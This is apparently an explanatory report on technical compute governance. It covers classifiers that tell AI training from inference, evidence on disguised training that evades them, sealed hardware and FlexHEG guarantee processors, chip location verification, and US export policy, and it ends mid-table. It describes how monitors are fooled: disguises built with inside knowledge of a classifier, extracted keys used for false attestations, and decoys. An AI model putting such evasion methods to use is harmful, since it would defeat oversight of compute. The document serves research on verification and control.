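The issuer of an operating license can stop a chip, but still needs a way to find out what the chip has been used for. The usual proposal is workload classification, or inferring the kind of job from signals such as power draw and memory use. Most of the research is on distinguishing training from inference, because some proposed agreements would restrict training but allow inference. A regulator could also approve jobs in advance, or slow down only certain kinds of work.

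### What training looks like from outside

A training step has three phases. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of text and makes predictions. In the backward pass, the chip calculates how much each parameter contributed to the errors. In the optimizer update, it changes the parameters accordingly. Inference uses only the forward pass.

The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. In the forward pass, each layer of the model multiplies its input by a table of parameters. In the backward pass, the chip does two multiplications of about the same size for each layer, one to find how the parameters should change and one to pass the error back to the previous layer. Training on a text therefore takes about three times as much arithmetic as reading it with a finished model. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari,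 2026) calls this a physical constraint that no disguise can remove. But an observer can't see the ratio directly, because a chip's power draw doesn't show how much text it has processed.

The timing of the signals is more useful. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the clearest sign of training is the optimizer update, when the chip mostly moves parameters in and out of memory, so its power draw dips briefly. Inference has a different pattern. The chip first reads the whole prompt at once (prefill), which keeps its arithmetic units busy, and then writes the answer one token at a time (decode), which leaves them waiting for memory.

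In a large cluster, thousands of chips go through the phases of training together, so the data center's power consumption can change sharply. While Meta was training its largest Llama 3.1 model, consumption jumped by tens of megawatts at a time, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Traffic between chips also differs between training and inference, because only training sends information backward through the model.

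Average arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it fetches from memory, can make other work look like training. Rahman and Tajdari measured it in 286 setups that involved no training, and in 101 of them, or 35 percent, it fell within the range typical of training. Numerical precision is also a poor guide, because developers such as DeepSeek now train large models on 8-bit numbers.

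### From cooperative data to disguised training

For some years, the standard figure for the accuracy of workload classification was 95 percent. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) reports that classifiers distinguished AI workloads across ten model architectures with this accuracy. The data came from a computing cluster at MIT, and *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) describes 3,430 labeled jobs with records of processor use, memory use and temperature. Ansari cites the figure as the accuracy of identifying AI training, but the original task seems to have been telling types of neural network apart. The cluster's users also had no reason to disguise their jobs.

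Reuel and colleagues listed as an open problem how to classify computing work in a way that customers cannot game. In April 2026, Ansari still found no systematic test of such classification. Rahman and Tajdari published one in June.

They used nine readings that Nvidia's processors already report: how busy the processor and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent to and received from the host computer. They took each reading once a second, which does not noticeably slow the chip and reveals nothing about the model or its data. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia processor, from a laptop graphics chip to the B200, for a total of about 117 chip-hours. Of these runs, 867 were training (421 of them disguised), 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video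 rendering. They divided the recordings into 30-second windows, calculated 166 statistics for each, and used these to train a random forest, a program that combines the answers of hundreds of decision trees.

The classifier labeled 98.2 percent of windows correctly. It detected 98.9 percent of the training (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of everything else (its false-positive rate). To see whether it worked on unfamiliar hardware, Rahman and Tajdari fitted it to data from eight of the nine processor models and tested it on the ninth. It was more than 99 percent accurate whichever model they left out.

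Over five rounds, they invented 20 families of disguise and retrained the classifier after each round. The results depended mainly on whether it had met a disguise before:

| Disguised training | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Families the classifier had learned from | 100% |
| New families designed without inside knowledge of the classifier, on average | 95.2% |
| New families using several chips | 99.6–100% |
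| New families designed with inside knowledge of the classifier | 43–87% |

The last row is the most relevant to a state that might steal a regulator's software. The multi-chip result is encouraging because any large training run needs many chips, but the experiments used at most eight, all in one machine. Rahman and Tajdari expect bigger runs to be easier to recognize because they involve so much communication, which is plausible, but they have not tested it. They also assume that the chip's owner cannot falsify the readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores timing and memory signals that do not depend on trusted hardware but have no cryptographic guarantees.

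Engineers can get far more detail from profiling tools, which record what each small program on the chip is doing. Rahman and Tajdari report that one such system, WAVE, identifies types of inference with 87 to 93 percent accuracy but makes jobs take 13 to 54 times as long. An inspector might accept that delay for a spot check, but no data center could operate that way routinely.

### Rare training and frequent false alarms

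A classifier that is 98 percent accurate can still raise mostly false alarms if few jobs are training. Suppose a cloud provider runs 100,000 jobs, of which 1,000 are training. At Rahman and Tajdari's rates, the classifier would catch 989 of the 1,000. It would also flag 3.06 percent of the other 99,000 jobs, or about 3,029. About a quarter of the 4,018 alarms would be correct.

In the experiment, 97 percent of the windows that the classifier flagged came from training runs, because more than half of all the runs were training. If training made up 10 percent of the provider's jobs, 78 percent of flags would be correct. If it made up 0.1 percent, only 3 percent of flags would be correct.

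These calculations are illustrative, because the published rates apply to 30-second windows and a job may last for days. An hour contains 120 windows, so a provider that reacted to every flagged window would see three or four false alarms an hour on an average innocent job. Waiting until several windows in a row looked like training would remove random errors, but it would not help a customer whose legitimate program consistently resembles training.

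Automatic blocking would therefore be hard to justify. In the example, it would stop three non-training jobs for every training job it caught, and some of that training would be permitted. For nine out of ten alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.11 percent, less than a twenty-fifth of the measured rate. The provider could get closer with a stricter threshold but would miss more training jobs.

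An alarm that only prompts a question does much less harm. If each of the 4,018 alarms took an hour to resolve, the work would occupy two full-time employees for a year. Many would take less time, since the provider knows its customers and can compare the flagged activity with what they said they would do. A regulator looking for a secret training run in a foreign data center has less information, but might accept more false alarms to reduce the chance of missing one.

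### Measuring the current and checking declarations

A chip's readings about itself pass through software that the chip's owner may control, a problem that a regulator's own sensor avoids. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and took 10 million measurements a second. They recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI activity, including idling. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other activity with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.

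They then recorded 680 samples of disguised training. For three of the four types of disguise, the classifier caught at least 99 percent of the disguised training, even when its own training data did not include that type. For the fourth, it caught 48 to 88 percent, which rose to at least 98 percent after they added a rule to detect the optimizer update. The disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent, so a run that normally takes 90 days would take between 125 and 293. Scher and Thiergart had suggested in 2024 that a disguise might slow training by about 20 percent, which they thought a state could accept. The measured slowdowns are larger, but a government that badly wanted the model might still accept them.

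Both classifiers learned from examples of training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead checks a chip against its operator's declaration. The operator declares what the chip will do, the verifier records the current while it does that work, and a monitor later raises an alarm if the current looks different. The monitor doesn't have to recognize training. Scher and Thiergart had proposed this method earlier, with inspectors getting temporary access to the code so that they know what work they are recording.

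Kimpson tested the monitor on one H200, with prefill, decode and idling as the declared work. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the training windows, including disguised ones. It also detected all 188 periods of training hidden among declared inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for most of that time. It generated text for only 28 minutes, which is too short to rule out as many as six false alarms an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 1,100 an hour across 10,000 chips.

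The method also depends on a complete and honest recording. When Kimpson left prefill out of the recording, the monitor flagged all prefill as undeclared. After a short recording from a single day, it flagged 29 percent of the same work on other days. These mistakes are visible, but if the chip does some training while the verifier is recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training without any sign that it is failing. Kimpson therefore recommends that verifiers witness the recordings and regularly test the monitor with training they have arranged.

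An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip did something undeclared. Scientific computing triggers the alarm as readily as training does. Kimpson compares the alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which requires inspectors to investigate but does not prove a violation.

The experiment used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters. A cloud company may serve dozens of models to customers whose demands change by the hour, and Kimpson did not test how much recording that would require. Measuring a whole building's power would take fewer sensors, but non-training loads can imitate training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models whole-building measurement and covers such loads.

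### Approving jobs and functions in advance

If chips ran only work approved in advance, a regulator would not have to recognize a job from its signals. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which a verifier examines and signs each job, and the chip refuses to run anything without a valid signature. In effect, the operating license covers one program instead of a period of time. In 2024 they rated the idea moderately feasible and estimated that it would take two to five years to develop.

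The verifier must see enough of the program to judge it, which could expose the developer's training methods, some of its most valuable secrets. Reviewing 100,000 jobs for ten minutes each would also take about 16,700 hours, or more than a year's work for eight people. The signature would have to cover the data as well as the code, because the same training program can produce very different models from different data.

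A list of allowed functions would need fewer decisions. In Scher and Thiergart's example, an authority certifies running the 70-billion-parameter Llama model on a particular Nvidia server and issues the exact code, which the customer can then run as often as it likes. They give this approach the same rating and development time as job signatures. The approval has to be this specific because a general routine for multiplying tables of numbers could also be used for training. IBM can define the permitted work on its specialty processors more broadly because it controls the operating system that sends work to them.

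Such a list would suit a company that serves a few finished models to many customers, although the company would need a new certificate each time it improved the code. The list would be nearly unworkable for a laboratory that rewrites its programs every day.

The opposite approach is to forbid certain functions, such as backpropagation, the calculation that makes up the backward pass. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of this as low, estimate that it would take 2 to 15 years to develop, and warn that it may be impossible. On the chip, backpropagation consists of the same multiplications as everything else. A ban would probably mean preventing developers from writing their own code outside approved software libraries.

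A regulator could also check work afterward. The operator would keep a detailed record of each job, and a verifier would repeat small parts of the job in a data center that both sides trust. If the results matched the record, the job's chip-hours would be accounted for. The operator would then have to show that the chip-hours not accounted for were too few for a prohibited training run.

How much this proves depends on the size of the data center. A thousand H100s need about 290 days to perform 10^25 operations, so if their owner can account for 90 percent of their time, the unexplained 10 percent would take nearly eight years to reach that total. With 100,000 chips, it would take 29 days. Declared and actual computation will also rarely match exactly. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared as 10^25 operations might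 use 1.5 × 10^25.

### Slowing down selected work

Restricting a job without disabling the whole chip is a separate problem from identifying it. Nvidia's mining limiter did both, but it only had to recognize one published algorithm. In July 2026, Ma, Forzani and two colleagues at Princeton University proposed controls that would slow language models more than other programs. They were mainly concerned with an AI system that had become dangerous while running, but a regulator could use the same controls on a customer's work.

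The four controls act on the chip's memory system. Three affect the L2 cache, a store of recently used data that all the processing cores share. They reduce its capacity, delay its responses, or limit how often it can respond. The fourth restricts access to the smaller memory inside each core. Ma and Forzani simulated the controls on a model of Nvidia's A100, cutting each resource to an eighth or increasing the delay eightfold. They expressed the extra hardware required in flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit.

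| Control | Loss of speed in prefill | Loss of speed in decode | Added flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache capacity | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| Cache delay | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| Cache reply rate | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Access to core memory | 63% | 17% | None |

Work slowed by 80 percent takes five times as long. Even 10,680 flip-flops are a negligible addition to a chip with tens of billions of transistors. The controls switch on within one clock cycle, and prefill settles at its new speed within 80,000 cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond. But these results come from a simulator. Nobody has built the controls into a chip, and the A100 is several generations old.

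The table shows that the controls distinguish the phases of inference very well, but there is less evidence that they distinguish AI from other work. Ma and Forzani tried them on six sample programs from scientific computing, graphics and data conversion. Five slowed far less than the language models did, and the exception was a physics simulation that relies heavily on core memory. But turning off processing cores slowed nearly everything. Six sample programs at their default settings cannot represent weather forecasting or molecular simulation, and a scientific program that multiplies large tables of numbers would probably slow as much as prefill does.

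Ma and Forzani did not test training. Like prefill, training processes many tokens at once, so the controls that slow prefill would probably slow training too. If so, they could not stop training without also slowing prefill, the prompt-reading step that a language model must complete before it can answer.

The controls also need a trigger, which Ma and Forzani leave to a separate system. If that system were a classifier, its false alarms would slow permitted jobs, though this would still be less harmful than blocking them. A provider could run a suspicious job at half speed while investigating, and an innocent customer would lose hours instead of the whole job.

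### Training that consists mostly of inference

All these methods become less useful if inference is part of training. In reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach models to reason, the model writes many attempts at a problem. A program or another model scores the attempts, and an update makes the successful ones more likely. Writing the attempts is inference, and according to *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), developers do it with the same software that serves finished models to customers.

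Generating text often takes up most of the work in reinforcement learning. For the reasoning version of its 32-billion-parameter model, *Olmo 3* (2025) describes using 8 servers for training and 20 for generating text. The training servers spent 75 percent of their time waiting for data, so the run used about five times as much compute for inference as for training. In another case the ratio was about 14 to 1. Generation's share also varies with the length of the answers. *Rollout Efficiency* found that generation took 49 percent of the time in one setup and 58 percent in another with longer reasoning. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that it can take up to 70 percent of computing resources when answers can run to 16,000 tokens. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports that it took 81 to 87 percent of the time in the second stage of reinforcement learning.

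This can be more than a minor finishing step. The second stage for CantoneseLLM used 1,697 chip-hours, while three other kinds of training used 327 combined.

A perfect classifier would label most of these chips as doing inference. A regulator that counted only the chips doing training would measure a sixth of the compute in the first Olmo example and a fifteenth in the second. At the first ratio, a run that used 10^25 operations in total would appear to have used about 1.7 × 10^24.

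The regulator could count the generation as training, but would then need to tell it apart from ordinary service to customers. One difference is that the servers regularly receive new parameters, because the model changes after every update. This traffic might be recognizable, but neither Gargiulo and Kulp nor Kimpson included reinforcement learning in their tests. Inspectors with access to the code would easily see that the generation is part of training.

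A reliable test of whether a chip is training a model would not show what the model is for. The same program and protein data could produce a model for designing vaccines or one for finding toxins. Rahman and Tajdari's readings protect customers' privacy because they reveal nothing about content, which also prevents them from revealing intent.

Scher and Thiergart accept that the size of a training run is only a proxy for danger. They expect some large runs could be safe if the developer made a good enough case. They also expect serious risks to come from inference on finished models, and from smaller runs as algorithms improve.

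Classification is far from making the distinctions that regulators draw. The US rule of November 2026, for example, exempts commercial recommender systems. Companies train both recommenders and language models, and none of these experiments tried to tell the two apart. An exporter using the exemption has to rely on what the customer says and on whatever code, contracts and business records the customer is willing to show.

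## Protecting the restriction from the chip's owner and from its controller

Operating licenses, meters and workload classifiers run on hardware that the customer owns and keeps in its own building, so a customer who can alter the hardware can remove the restriction. But making the restriction impossible for the customer to remove gives power to whoever controls it, and buyers may refuse a chip that a foreign government could shut down.

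### What a chip can prove about itself

Many processors already have a trusted execution environment, a protected mode that keeps programs and data secret from the rest of the computer, including its operating system. It also produces attestations, for which the chip takes a digital fingerprint of its firmware at startup and signs the fingerprint with a secret key held in its hardware. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which covers AI data centers, explains that a remote party can check the chip's identity and firmware this way before sending it sensitive data, without trusting the computer the chip is plugged into.

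Attestation could also help auditors check how someone has used a chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes systems that sign a record of all the software and data loaded for a training run. An auditor who receives the full logs can compare them with the signed record. However, the owner does not have to use this protected mode, and the chip can run other software without leaving a record. An auditor would notice this only if the owner had to account for all of the chip's time.

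Nvidia sells this technology because customers want to hide their models and data from cloud providers. The first version worked only within a single machine. According to VentureBeat, the Vera Rubin NVL72 system, announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection among its 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors.

These features protect much better against software attacks than against an owner with a laboratory. Petrie and Aarne note that researchers sometimes find serious flaws even without opening the hardware, and that Nvidia does not claim to resist sophisticated physical tampering. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with specialized equipment might extract a chip's secret key, which another device could then use to make false attestations that pass every check. They did not try this on an Nvidia chip, but infer it from the company's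 documentation and from attacks on other hardware.

A regulator could avoid relying on the chips. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose tapping every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. The taps would record hashes, short codes that do not reveal the data but would expose any later change to it. An auditor could pick some hashes and require the operator to send the original data to a secure facility for checking. This is meant to make it infeasible to send the results of undisclosed work out over those cables. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, but they had not built one by June 2026. Guards would still have to stop people from carrying results out of the building.

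### Seals and sensors

A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that someone has opened it. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use for nuclear material. Some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, but defeating the seals on a large share of the chips in a data center without anyone noticing would be much harder. The method helps little if inspectors cannot visit or if the harm is done before they arrive.

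A device in a tamper-responsive enclosure automatically erases its secret keys if sensors detect a breach, so it can no longer sign attestations. The enclosure's walls might contain a fine conductive mesh whose electrical properties change if it is disturbed. Other sensors can detect radiation, lasers or sudden changes in temperature, and a battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off.

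The chip can still calculate after the keys are erased. To prevent further use, the device would have to disable the chip permanently, for example by setting thousands or millions of one-time switches spread through its circuits. A false alarm would then destroy an expensive chip. At one false alarm per thousand chips a year, a data center with 100,000 chips would lose 100 of them each year.

IBM and a company called Private Machines already sell small sealed processors that store cryptographic keys. In early 2025, four such devices held the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's security standard for this equipment. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, but that the cost per device is hard to estimate. That cost matters because an attacker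 would need thousands of chips for a large training run.

### Heat, cables and repairs

A key-storing processor produces little heat, whereas Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. O'Gara and colleagues expect that adapting enclosures to AI chips may take substantial work, because the enclosure has to let heat out without giving an attacker a way in. Air could pass through metal foam that leaves no straight path to the chip, or liquid could circulate inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second liquid at the wall.

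The wall itself could also conduct the heat. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, made a rough calculation for 700 watts passing from a chip of 820 square millimeters through 2 centimeters of copper:

temperature difference = (heat × thickness) ÷ (conductivity × area) = (700 × 0.02) ÷ (401 × 0.00082) ≈ 42°C

If the outside of the copper stayed at 20°C, the chip would run at about 62°C, which is acceptable. But the formula leaves out the joint between the chip and the copper, and the outer surface would still need cooling to stay at 20°C.

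Data has to cross the boundary as well, and the device must encrypt it to prevent the owner from reading or changing it on the way. Petrie and Aarne assume that protecting each byte takes about 75 operations. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so encrypting its traffic would take the following shares of its capacity:

| Traffic | Gigabytes per second | Share of the chip's capacity |
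|---|---|---|
| Between the chip and its memory | 3,000 | 11% |
| NVLink, to nearby chips | 900 | 3% |
| To the host computer and wider network | 128 | 0.5% |

Putting the memory inside the enclosure avoids the largest of these overheads. Dedicated circuits could handle the remaining encryption without slowing the AI chip's arithmetic, but they would take up space and use power. The figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, and nobody has measured the overhead on a sealed chip.

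A manufacturer could enclose a whole rack. This enclosure would be easier to design because it would not have to fit closely around each chip. But AI chips fail often, and opening the enclosure to repair them would undermine its purpose. If each chip had a 5 percent chance of failing in a year, there would be a 97.5 percent chance that at least one chip in a rack of 72 would fail that year. Spare chips inside the rack would help. If each chip had its own enclosure instead, technicians could replace a faulty unit as they do now, but every unit would need its own sensors and cooling.

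### A guarantee processor beside the AI chip

The most ambitious proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), puts a second processor in the enclosure to check the AI chip's work. A memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (August 2024), specified that nobody should be able to bypass the checks without permanently disabling the chip, and that decision-makers should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency then commissioned a three-part study, which opens with an overview by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025).

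The second processor, called the guarantee processor, sits on the path between the AI chip and everything outside the enclosure. It can therefore see the data and instructions going in and out, and block them if they break a rule. To limit the size of a training run, the system could work like this:

1. The operator declares which devices will exchange data during the job.
2. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the devices it will send data to. It may also have to ask an outside authority for approval.
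3. It encrypts everything that leaves the enclosure so that only those devices can read it.
4. It attaches a signed receipt to each result, stating how many operations went into producing it.
5. The next device adds its own operations and passes the receipt on, so that the finished model carries a total.

Operating licenses for single chips cannot prevent 10,000 chips from combining their separate allowances in one large run. The receipts would solve this problem because they follow the work from chip to chip. They should also handle reinforcement learning better than a workload classifier does, because text that a model generates for its own training would carry a receipt too. The final receipt might state only that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations, which would keep the exact figure secret. A developer could still do some of the computation elsewhere and bring in the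 results as ordinary training data. This problem is unsolved, but Petrie and colleagues think it is probably solvable.

The guarantee processor would accept new rules only if enough of the authorized parties had signed them. Those parties might be several governments, or just the chip's owner. The processor could also require an update every three months or so and block the chip if none arrived.

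Restrictions by purpose are hard to enforce even with a device that monitors everything. The device could not determine, for example, whether someone searching software for security flaws intended to fix them or exploit them. Partly for this reason, Petrie and colleagues abandoned their coauthor David Dalrymple's original idea of a chip that would enforce every rule by itself, without any authority knowing its owner or location. That would have required nearly flawless hardware and software from the start. They expect early versions to need occasional inspections, and therefore a register of owners and locations.

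### Feasibility and prototypes

In both 2024 and 2025, the FlexHEG proposal expressed confidence that some version of FlexHEG was technically feasible. It expressed less certainty about how secure FlexHEG could be without making chips much more expensive or slower, and predicted that early versions would compromise on security and on the complexity of the rules.

Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers might tolerate an overhead of 1 to 2 percent in typical cases, 5 percent if regulations required it, and 20 percent with high-level support. Encrypting the NVLink traffic could by itself exceed the lowest of these figures. The guarantee processor might also repeat a sample of the AI chip's calculations. Keeping up with just one of the 192 processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip would take about 0.5 percent of the whole chip's computing power. The overhead of passing all of a chip's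 traffic through another processor is unknown, and Ansari found in April 2026 that published research had not addressed it.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build FlexHEG into all leading designs. Older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. A replacement network card could be ready sooner, and Amazon already uses its own cards in Nvidia systems. But such a card sits on the path to the wider network, not on the faster NVLink connections between nearby chips.

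The 2024 memo set a goal of compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. At the time, a team was building a proof of concept from standard parts for less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor, but did not intend it to meet all the security requirements. A prototype that measured power use in detail also existed by April 2025. No complete sealed device seems to have appeared by late 2026.

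### The dispute over kill switches

In the summer of 2025, China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained hidden access points, according to *Nvidia Firmly Denies Any Secret Backdoors or Kill Switches in Its GPUs* (Kicevski, 2025). Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, denied that it did. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) describes his statement as an attempt to reassure regulators and the public.

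Reber also opposed any future requirement for such features. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* points out that its processors run medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems, and argues that a built-in control would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Reber cites the Clipper Chip as a precedent. The US government introduced it in 1993 to encrypt communications while keeping a way to read them. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government's access undermined users' confidence. Reber accepts optional software that the customer controls, but compares a hardwired switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the buyer's parking brake.

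Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, and some of it does not apply to the main proposals. The Clipper Chip gave officials access to the contents of messages, which an operating license does not have to do. FlexHEG's designers also want to publish the design and to keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger the response remotely.

The warning about a single point of failure is harder to dismiss, because anyone who stole a licensor's signing key could authorize every smuggled chip. If the key also approved changes to the rules, the thief could issue an update that stopped legitimate chips. Losing the key could be just as bad, since chips around the world would use up their allowances and nobody could renew them. Petrie and colleagues' 2024 report lists a stolen or deleted key among the failures designers still had to work out how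 to handle.

Buyers might also turn to other suppliers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports an argument that even a requirement to track chips could drive foreign customers to China's Huawei, although Huawei was then far behind in quality and scale. If they switched, American firms would lose sales and more of the world's computing power would be outside any American restriction.

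China's reaction to the H20 somewhat supports this concern. According to the financial site Parameter, Chinese officials stopped domestic technology companies from buying Nvidia hardware after security reviews. It is hard to know how much of this was due to suspicion, because China also wants to build up its own chip industry. But Nvidia was denying that the chip had a feature nobody had shown to exist, and a chip that did stop working without American permission would be much harder to defend to a foreign regulator.

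### Sharing the keys

FlexHEG's designers have tried to make the controller easier to trust. Because the guarantee processor is much simpler than an AI chip, its maker could publish the whole design without revealing the AI chip's secrets. Inspectors could then scan randomly chosen processors to check that they matched the design. A device might also contain three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and follow the majority if they disagreed.

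Several parties can also share control over the rules. Suppose there are five key holders and any three can approve an update. A thief would have to steal three keys, and the system would still work if two were lost. But three holders could block an update by refusing to sign. If all five had to sign, a thief would need all five keys, but any one holder could block an update. Where chips need regular approval to keep running, a single government holding a key could then shut down everyone's chips.

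Petrie and colleagues suggest a fallback for such cases, in which an owner could always return to a simple, permanently approved set of rules, such as a maximum cluster size. A failed renewal would then interrupt large training runs but not a hospital's small system. The fallback would also prevent a regulator from stopping small-scale misuse.

Another option is to give up enforcement and use the hardware only to verify claims. Owners would decide whether to share signed evidence about their work, and inspectors would look for tampering. Petrie and colleagues argue that this would give governments no new coercive power. The enclosure would also need only to reveal tampering, as Ansari recommends. However, verification cannot stop a prohibited run, and its deterrent effect depends on how other governments respond when they find one.

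These answers suit an agreement between governments better than they suit export controls. In a treaty, China could hold one of the keys and help inspect the factories. Under US export law, the US government sets the conditions alone, and it would be strange for it to share that power with the country it is trying to restrict. Even after reading the full published design, a Chinese buyer could still object that another government decides whether the chip runs.

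### Locating a chip by signal delay

US lawmakers have concentrated on a more modest requirement, verifying the location of exported chips. Location verification addresses the smuggling they are most worried about, uses features that chips already have, and does not require anyone to be able to turn a chip off. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan also called on the government to explore it.

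The usual method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge, and the chip returns a signed answer. No signal can travel faster than light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so:

maximum distance = 300 km × response time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip answers a signal from a landmark in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometers away, so it cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but cannot make it seem closer. Several landmarks can narrow down the area without revealing an exact address. Satellite positioning would be less suitable because its signals are weak inside data centers and easy to fake.

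Real answers take longer than the formula's minimum because light is about a third slower in optical fiber, cables do not run straight, and the chip needs time to sign. The landmarks therefore have to be fairly close to the data centers. Transformer cites estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million and that the system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each. The servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total, which is very little for an industry of this size. A demonstration on H100s used rented Google servers, so dedicated ones may not be necessary.

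The measurement shows that whatever holds the chip's key is nearby. If someone extracted the key, a decoy could answer from the approved site while the chip worked elsewhere. Tee and Happel propose instead identifying the chip by tiny manufacturing differences. Their program makes the chip's processing units race to reach a shared counter, in a pattern that depends on a random number from the landmark. The order in which they reach it differs from chip to chip. In 480 runs on 24 Nvidia H200s, the program identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time. When it could use the better of two runs, it was right every time.

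That test was small, and Tee and Happel do not yet know whether the fingerprints stay the same as a chip ages, heats up or moves. Timing is another difficulty, because each run took about 2.9 seconds. A variation of 1 percent would add 29 milliseconds of uncertainty, enough for light to travel 4,350 kilometers and back. An owner who found a way to run the program faster could also use the time saved to hide having moved the chip.

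### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location verification for advanced AI chips. It would also require manufacturers to report credible information about diversion, and the department to study further safeguards against misuse and theft. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026.

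Industry groups doubted that tracking was feasible and asked for a full technical review before Congress legislated. Some critics also called the schedule unrealistic. The 2025 bill allowed 180 days after enactment, while major changes to a chip's design normally take two to three years. But the method may not need a new design, since Nvidia's processors already contain the necessary key, Petrie told Transformer. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimated that a systematic rollout could take as little as six months.

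The bill's supporters attached it to the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate's version of the defense bill included it, and that the Trump administration had discussed it with lawmakers without endorsing it. According to the journalist Maggie Eastland, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on December 3, 2026, to include the bill in the final text, and his was the last approval needed for its inclusion. The same package contained the AI Overwatch Act, which deals with chip sales to China. Congress still had to pass the defense bill. Eastland describes the expected requirement for exported chips as either location tracking or inventory monitoring that could prevent their diversion to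 China and other countries of concern.

Nvidia moved in the same direction shortly before the final negotiations. Its Fleet Intelligence software estimates a chip's location from operating data and network delays. Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software was unlikely to do much against smuggling while it was optional, because operators could decline to install it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, cloud companies in the region then reportedly had to enroll to get official partner status and preferred access to chips. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced a wider requirement for all non-US neoclouds, which are companies that specialize in renting out AI chips.

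Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites but has not disclosed any penalties for noncompliance, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the software uses attestation to confirm the identity of Nvidia's two newest generations of chips. It also runs on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but without that check.

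Officials can use location checks to detect that a chip has left the country named in its export license, and the checks make it harder for a shell company to pretend that it still has chips it has passed on. But they do not limit the amount or purpose of the computing, so any such limit has to come from another rule. A chip in an approved data center in Malaysia can train any model for as long as its owner likes, and a customer in China can rent it over the internet.

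## Quotas of chips for countries and buyers, 2025–2026

In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to ration AI chips for most of the world. A year later, the Trump administration began licensing limited numbers of a fast Nvidia chip, the H200, for buyers in China. Both policies worked by counting chips at the sale, so neither needed new hardware.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule, divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, had no limit on the number of chips they could have. China and other countries under a US arms embargo could expect to be refused chips. All other countries, including Poland, India and Yemen, were given quotas.

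The rule set its quotas in aggregate total processing performance (TPP), and the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws and policies, gives the exact figures. An H100 scores about 15,832, so they convert as follows:

| Buyer | Limit (millions of TPP) | H100s |
|---|---|---|
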